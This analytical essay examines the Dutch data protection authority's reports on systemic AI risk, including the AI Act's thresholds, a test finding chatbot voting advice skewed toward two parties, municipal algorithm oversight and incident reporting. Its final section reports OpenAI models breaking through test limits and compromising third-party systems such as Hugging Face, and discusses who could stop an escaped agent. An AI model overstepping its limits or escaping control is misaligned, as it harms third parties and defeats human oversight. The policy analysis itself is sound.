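The AP uses high-speed trading as a test case. On 6 May 2010, by its account, the New York stock market fell by more than 1,000 points in five minutes. A large American investment fund had used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date. The sales pushed prices down and triggered more automated selling, until circuit breakers paused trading. The AP sees a similar pattern in the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, when about $7 billion disappeared in 40 minutes, $3.2 billion of it in the first minute. Simple programs were enough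 to produce this pattern because they reacted to falling prices in similar ways and much faster than people could.

The flash crash supports the AP's first premise, that a system needs little computing power to cause systemic harm. The second premise, about Article 51, is incomplete because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of business users. In its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government likewise wrote that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to interact with other hardware and software might create systemic risks, which the model's developer would have to assess and reduce.

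These criteria apply only to general-purpose models, so the AP is right that Article 51 does not cover its test case, the trading algorithm. A program that only follows fixed rules may not even count as AI under the Act.

This may not be a flaw in the Act. Its legislators used "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so the AP is criticising Article 51 for failing to do something it was never meant to do. MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets, already requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems under control, and exchanges to be able to halt trading. So although the flash crash shows how systemic risk arises, it is a poor example of a gap in European law.

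The AP's argument is stronger for recruitment and agents. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, providers of recruitment systems must check their own systems for bias. Ten systems could each pass with the same small bias, and the rules would not require anyone to measure their combined effect on applicants. Similarly, each agent in the cloud scenario might meet every requirement that applies to it. Lowering the compute threshold would not solve either problem. Someone would need to be responsible for examining groups of systems and have the power to demand information from all the organisations involved.

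The compute threshold also becomes a less reliable guide to what models can do unless the Commission keeps adjusting it, because better training methods let developers achieve the same capabilities with less computation. This is a reason to test capabilities directly, but it does not support the AP's broader point, because even a perfect capability test would not identify the trading algorithm.

### Dangers from a single powerful model

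The code of practice for general-purpose models starts from the dangers of the most capable models and specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The AP's six examples only partly overlap with these four.

Cyber offence is the systemic risk that most closely matches dependence on a few providers. The AP warns that attackers can use AI to find weaknesses more efficiently and exploit them at the same time, and that attacks can spread through shared AI components, cloud platforms and automated security services. Even an organisation with good security can be harmed by a weakness at a supplier.

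In July 2026 the AP called on the government to improve digital security because AI was increasing the risk of phishing and cyberattacks, according to Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026). The AP counted 1,742 account takeovers in 2025, up from 607 the year before. Phishing used to be mainly a result of data leaks, but it was increasingly causing them as well, so one leak could lead to another. The figures do not show how many of the attacks involved AI.

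The AP treats loss of control more lightly. It notes that agents can pursue their goals in unexpected ways, and it wants people to be able to stop them. It worries mainly that many agents together could become unmanageable. It does not discuss the possibility that one model could deceive its developers or resist being switched off.

The AP focuses its discussion of manipulation on recommendation algorithms, disinformation and chatbots that give distorted answers. It pays less attention to models that could become unusually good at persuading people.

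The chapter does not mention chemical or biological weapons. This may follow from the AP's method, which explains how a manageable risk grows as it spreads through a market or network. A model that helped one person make a biological weapon could threaten society without market concentration or a feedback loop. The omission has limited practical effect, because the AI Office supervises the developers on these risks. Still, anyone using RAN 6 as a general overview of systemic risks from AI would miss one of the most serious.

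The four risks specified in the code do not include dependence on one provider, algorithmic trading or discrimination in recruitment. A developer can test whether its model gives dangerous instructions, but it may not know how many hospitals or employers rely on the same product. Regulators are better placed to find out if organisations have to tell them.

### Three lines of defence and the lesson from banking

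To manage systemic risks, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens borrows a model with three lines of defence from the Dutch central bank.

The first line of action is to remove threats. Regulators need broad analyses and scenarios to see where weaknesses are developing, and politicians and policymakers can then act against excessive concentration or dependence. The AP contributes through its RAN reports, the partnership of Dutch digital regulators and a European forum where supervisors exchange information.

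The second line is to build resilience. Developers and users should design systems to withstand disruption. A ministry could, for instance, build its software so that it can switch between language models. Technical standards are an important part of this line because they translate the law into design requirements, but most of the AI Act's standards are not ready yet.

The third line is to limit the damage. Organisations can isolate affected systems, switch to alternatives or use circuit breakers to stop a cascade. The details differ by sector, because a hospital and a stock exchange cannot shut down in the same way.

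The AP credits years of work by supervisors, legislators and banks with making the banking sector more stable, and believes that the right effort can achieve the same for AI. It concludes from the banking example that only collective and coordinated action can control systemic risks.

The comparison between banking and AI holds best for how risks spread. Banks with similar investments may all sell at once, much as trading algorithms or cloud agents may all act at once, and a bank that looks safe on its own may still endanger others. It therefore makes sense in both fields to stress-test several organisations together.

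The comparison with finance holds less well for the means of control. Bank supervisors license banks, receive regular figures from them and can require them to hold more capital. They can measure what one bank owes another in euros, but there is no common unit for how much a government department depends on a language model. Exchanges also have the authority to pause trading, whereas agents from different companies may interact across many networks with no central operator. A stock market can absorb a pause of a few minutes much more easily than an electricity grid can.

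The AP's coordinating department has none of the bank supervisors' powers. It can call for stress tests, but it cannot require a cloud company or a model developer to take part. The AP's budget is also due to shrink in 2027. The coordination that the AP considers essential will therefore depend on ministries and regulators with stronger powers and, for the largest models, on the AI Office.

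## Democratic control and incident reporting

The AP can warn about AI, but elected politicians and voters have to decide what to do about it. The AP thinks they are poorly placed to decide. A few technology companies have growing influence over what voters read, many municipal councils do not know which algorithms their municipality uses, and AI incidents often stay hidden.

### Chatbots, search and public opinion

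In RAN 3, the Dutch Data Protection Authority traced online information from its creation to its readers. Generative AI makes false material cheap to produce. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the primary. Recommendation algorithms, which platforms design to keep people watching advertisements, then determine how far such material spreads. People who know that fakes exist may also stop believing genuine recordings.

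The AP asked for labels and watermarks on AI-generated material, ways to trace where content comes from, and more control for users over what platforms recommend. It noted that almost all the large platforms it compared reduced their number of Dutch-speaking moderators between October 2023 and April 2024. But it accepted that the effect of AI on democracy is hard to measure, and that nobody can clearly identify AI or social media as the cause of polarisation.

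By RAN 6, the AP was also worried about chatbots replacing search engines. A traditional search engine lists websites that the user can compare, while a chatbot summarises them and cites its sources less often, so its errors and biases are harder to notice. The AP believes this shift concentrates "opinion power", the ability to influence public opinion, in fewer companies.

The AP's main example of this power comes from Romania. More than 25,000 social media accounts urged people to vote for one presidential candidate, recommendation algorithms spread the messages widely, and the country had to hold the election again. The AP does not mention chatbots in its account of the case, and its evidence on them comes mainly from its own test.

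### The voting-advice test

The AP published the test about a week before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It used two established Dutch voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask users to respond to about 30 statements and compare their answers with the positions of the parties. The AP used these statements to build profiles of invented voters, each matching a particular party. It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, asked for the three most suitable parties, and checked whether the advice fitted the party that the profile was built to match.

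Press accounts differ on how many profiles the test used. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. The two figures cannot both be right, because the coverage names at least eleven parties, and 200 profiles for each would make at least 2,200.

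The main result was that the chatbots strongly favoured two parties. They put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. If the AP used equal numbers of profiles for eleven or more parties, an accurate adviser would have put these two first in fewer than one case in five.

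Among the other parties, D66, the SP, the VVD and the PvdD came first much less often, and the BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never did, as Security Management's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies* reports. The chatbots rarely suggested the CDA even to voters whose views matched its own. The AP calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which one party on each side draws in the voters around it.

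Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models are statistical machines, for which a prominent party on the right may be a safe choice. They may also fail to distinguish between parties with similar programmes. Prominence is a plausible partial explanation, since the two favoured parties were leading in the polls. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

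The test is good evidence that these chatbots gave poor voting advice, because the AP knew which party each profile should lead to and the errors went in a consistent direction across many profiles. However, the test cannot separate bias from lack of knowledge, since a chatbot biased against the CDA would produce the same result as one that lacked information about the party's positions. The published percentages cover only the first of the three suggestions each voter would have seen. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

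The test also did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. A survey in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) gives an idea of how many people might have been exposed: 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 thought they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4 per cent of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9 per cent of older people. These are only intentions, and people who do ask a chatbot may well consult other sources too. Still, in a parliament with many parties, a small shift in votes can decide several seats.

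The AP wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they already refuse to explain how to make a weapon. Providers had earlier announced such measures, but the AP found that they often did not work. It repeated its warning before the 2026 municipal elections. By then there were also dedicated AI voting aids, such as keus.nl, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Parliamentary questions and answers published by the Tweede Kamer describe such aids' answers as unreliable even when the aids are given very strict instructions.

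Some researchers see a use for chatbots that inform voters without recommending a party. Michel Schimpf's team built Wahl.Chat for the German election of February 2025. It answers questions from party manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto has nothing on the subject. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University found that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot alongside a voting guide and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu also opposes asking a chatbot whom to vote for. A ban on recommendations would allow such tools. However, informing voters is hard to separate from recommending a party, because a chatbot can influence a voter by describing one party more warmly than another.

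The law offers little help for now. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which may cover a dedicated voting aid. A general chatbot is harder to fit into that category because its maker does not offer it for that purpose. The high-risk rules have also been postponed to December 2027.

### What councils know about their algorithms

When the AP writes about democratic control, it usually means control over the government's own algorithms. It describes a cycle in which elected representatives decide whether and how the government may use AI, officials work within those limits and report back, and audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists independently check the results. The representatives then adjust the limits.

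An Amsterdam pilot described in RAN 3 shows why the AP considers this a political matter. The city tested an algorithm that helped decide which welfare applications to investigate. By law, people with too much money cannot receive welfare. Yet after training on past cases, the model was more likely to select someone with a debt of about €10,000 than someone with savings. There may be a statistical reason for this, but the city council should decide whether to investigate people because they are in debt.

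To find out whether the cycle works, the AP surveyed local government in March and April 2024. It received answers from 85 municipal organisations, 35 local audit offices and 27 councillors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that:

- 28 per cent of the municipal organisations were sure they had an overview of their algorithms (the main text has "just over 20%");
- 11 per cent had received findings or recommendations on algorithms from a supervisory body in the previous three years;
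- 92 per cent wanted frameworks or clear rules for democratic control;
- three-quarters of the councillors agreed that councils do not really discuss algorithms and AI;
- fewer than one in ten audit offices had published research on the subject in the previous five years.

This is partly due to a lack of money. One audit office had €30,000 a year for all its investigations. Lack of knowledge is another problem, and one councillor asked whether there was a sample list of questions that councils could use.

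The survey covered only 27 councillors, so it is weak evidence about councillors in general. The finding about overviews is stronger because it comes from the organisations that should have them, and they had no obvious reason to make themselves look worse. Almost three-quarters of the municipalities that estimated how many algorithms they used called their estimate uncertain or very uncertain.

In February 2025 the AP turned these findings into advice for the Senate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, a position paper, sets six conditions for democratic control:

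- administrators and civil servants know enough to judge a system they buy and foresee its effects;
- there are enough trained staff for human control of AI systems;
- audit offices and ombudsmen have the money to investigate;
- the government is open about its algorithms throughout the cycle;
- representatives make time for the subject, including outside their digital affairs committees;
- representatives have access to independent expertise.

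The paper also warns against expecting too much from the AI Act. An organisation can comply with the Act without its council hearing about the system, because the Act does not regulate when representatives become involved or what they learn. Many simple algorithms fall outside the Act. The AP therefore called for compulsory audits of risky algorithms, whether or not they count as AI.

### The fight over compulsory registration

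Democratic control requires that representatives can find out which algorithms exist. The Netherlands has a public register in which government organisations describe their algorithms, but registration is largely voluntary. In 2022 the government first promised to make it compulsory, and the AP has pressed for this ever since.

In RAN 6 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared the register with the ministries' AI Act inventory, which listed 370 algorithms. The register contained 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies in July 2025 and 232 by late November. If all 232 were also in the inventory, more than a third of the inventory was still missing from the register. The real gap may be larger, since the register can also include simple algorithms that an inventory for the AI Act could leave out.

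The number of entries is also a poor measure of openness. Between June and December 2025, almost 20 per cent of new or amended entries concerned secure email or anonymising documents, and 15 per cent concerned municipal work in welfare and care. Some organisations registered systems with serious consequences for people, such as the police's facial recognition system and the child protection board's system for predicting whether young sex offenders will reoffend, but many municipalities had registered nothing.

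The cabinet replied to RAN 4 in August 2025. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties agreed that more work was needed. It pointed out that central government organisations had promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year, and it was exploring whether to make registration compulsory. According to the AP, the cabinet then ended this exploration by listing the measures it was already taking other than compulsory registration. The AP asked the next cabinet to include compulsory registration in its coalition agreement.

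The case for requiring organisations to register their algorithms is fairly strong, because three years of promises and encouragement had left large gaps in registration. A requirement would not by itself make the entries useful. An organisation without an overview of its algorithms cannot register them all, but a requirement would give it a reason to compile one.

All this evidence concerns the government's use of algorithms, mostly by municipalities, so we can learn little from it about who controls the development of frontier models. A council that refuses to buy a chatbot still has no say in what an American company trains or releases. Some of the same problems do arise with frontier models, however. One municipal respondent explained that most organisations rely on suppliers for information about an algorithm and cannot properly test it for bias themselves. This problem is worse with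 a large language model, because the supplier keeps its training data largely secret. If register entries also named the underlying model, parliament could see how much of the government depends on one provider, but not what the model can do.

### Learning about incidents from the news

In RAN 2 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cautiously estimated that the risks of algorithms and AI had increased over the previous year. In RAN 3 it warned that incidents could become more frequent, and that governments might notice them too late or not at all. By summer 2025 it rated the country's ability to detect and learn from incidents as "insufficient progress", and it repeated this rating in RAN 6. Its reasons were that incidents often remain hidden, that organisations do not learn enough from those that come to light, and that they are not preparing for the incident reports the law will require.

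RAN 6 mentions a growing number of psychosis cases linked to chatbots, and American parents who sued OpenAI after their teenage son's suicide. The AP expects the real number of incidents affecting mental health to be higher, because some are hard to see. This is likely, since such conversations are private and only the provider has a record of them all. But without systematic reports, nobody can tell how much higher the number is, or how often a chatbot caused the harm.

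Because nothing better is available, the AP uses an OECD monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents and about hazards that could lead to one. The number of these reports is rising, but their share of all AI news has fallen slightly. A growing share of the coverage concerns fake images and video, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and disruption of the labour market, while the share about privacy, biometric data, health and self-driving vehicles is shrinking.

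The AP acknowledges that news coverage does not perfectly represent what happens. Elections, for instance, cause peaks in reports about election interference. If privacy's share of coverage falls, journalists may have lost interest or may now report the same problems under another heading. The monitor also misses anything companies keep quiet. It can show what the public is hearing about but is a weak basis for deciding which risks are growing.

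### Two reporting duties in the AI Act

The AI Act should produce better information. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two articles require companies to report such incidents:

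| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems, for example for recruitment |
| Who reports | The developer of the model | The provider of the system |
| To whom | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | At most 15 days; 10 after a death, 2 for widespread breaches or disrupted critical infrastructure |
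| In force | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In practice from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment |

The reporting duty in Article 73 will not apply until the postponed high-risk rules do. The AP's complaint that organisations are not preparing is understandable, but so is their delay, because Dutch law does not yet specify which authorities will receive the reports.

Even when both duties apply, they will leave gaps. A chatbot that runs on a smaller model and has no high-risk use falls under neither. The distorted voting advice would probably not have led to a report, because no single answer caused the kind of serious harm the Act describes. Small biases spread across many recruitment systems would probably go unreported for the same reason. A supervisor might find such patterns by combining many small complaints, but the Act does not require companies to report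 those.

In its reply to RAN 4, the cabinet did not address any of this. It agreed that AI brings new incidents, "as the AP rightly points out", and referred to the Act's documentation and transparency duties for developers. It announced no measures for reporting incidents, although the duty under Article 55 had taken effect less than three weeks earlier.

### Who could act when an agent escapes

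Incident reporting became more urgent in the summer of 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models had broken through the limits set for them and compromised third-party systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day as an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

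A month later the case reached the Dutch Senate. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked five members of the government which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate, limit and, if necessary, immediately stop a threat from an AI system's own behaviour. In December 2024 the intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had concluded that AI gaining control over people was "for now" no threat to national security. They expected the danger to come mainly from people deliberately misusing AI. Nicolaï asked whether the events of 2026 had changed that assessment.

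Under a draft law, the general intelligence service AIVD would investigate people and organisations whose aims or activities suggest that they endanger the state. If an agent attacks a network while carrying out a legitimate test, its developer may have had no such aim. The senator asked whether the subject of the investigation would then be the company, its managers, the software or the computers it runs on. The police face a similar problem, because computer intrusion is a crime only if it is intentional.

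If an American company's agent broke out of a test and copied patient records from a Dutch hospital, only the AI Office could order the developer under the AI Act to restrict the model. Even that power would be uncertain if the company had not released the model, since pure research models fall outside the Act's definition. The national cyber security centre could help the hospital and warn others, but it could not switch off an agent running on servers in the United States.

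The AP would have a role because of the patient records. Under the GDPR, the hospital would normally have to notify it within 72 hours of discovering the leak, and the AP could investigate whether the hospital had secured the data properly. If the developer had its European base in Ireland, the Irish authority would take the lead.

The hospital might also not know that an AI agent was responsible. Its notification has to describe the leak, the likely consequences and the measures taken, but not who or what caused it. The developer might know what its agent had done and report this to the AI Office in Brussels. Unless the AI Office or the developer also informed the Dutch authorities, the AP could treat the case as an ordinary hack.
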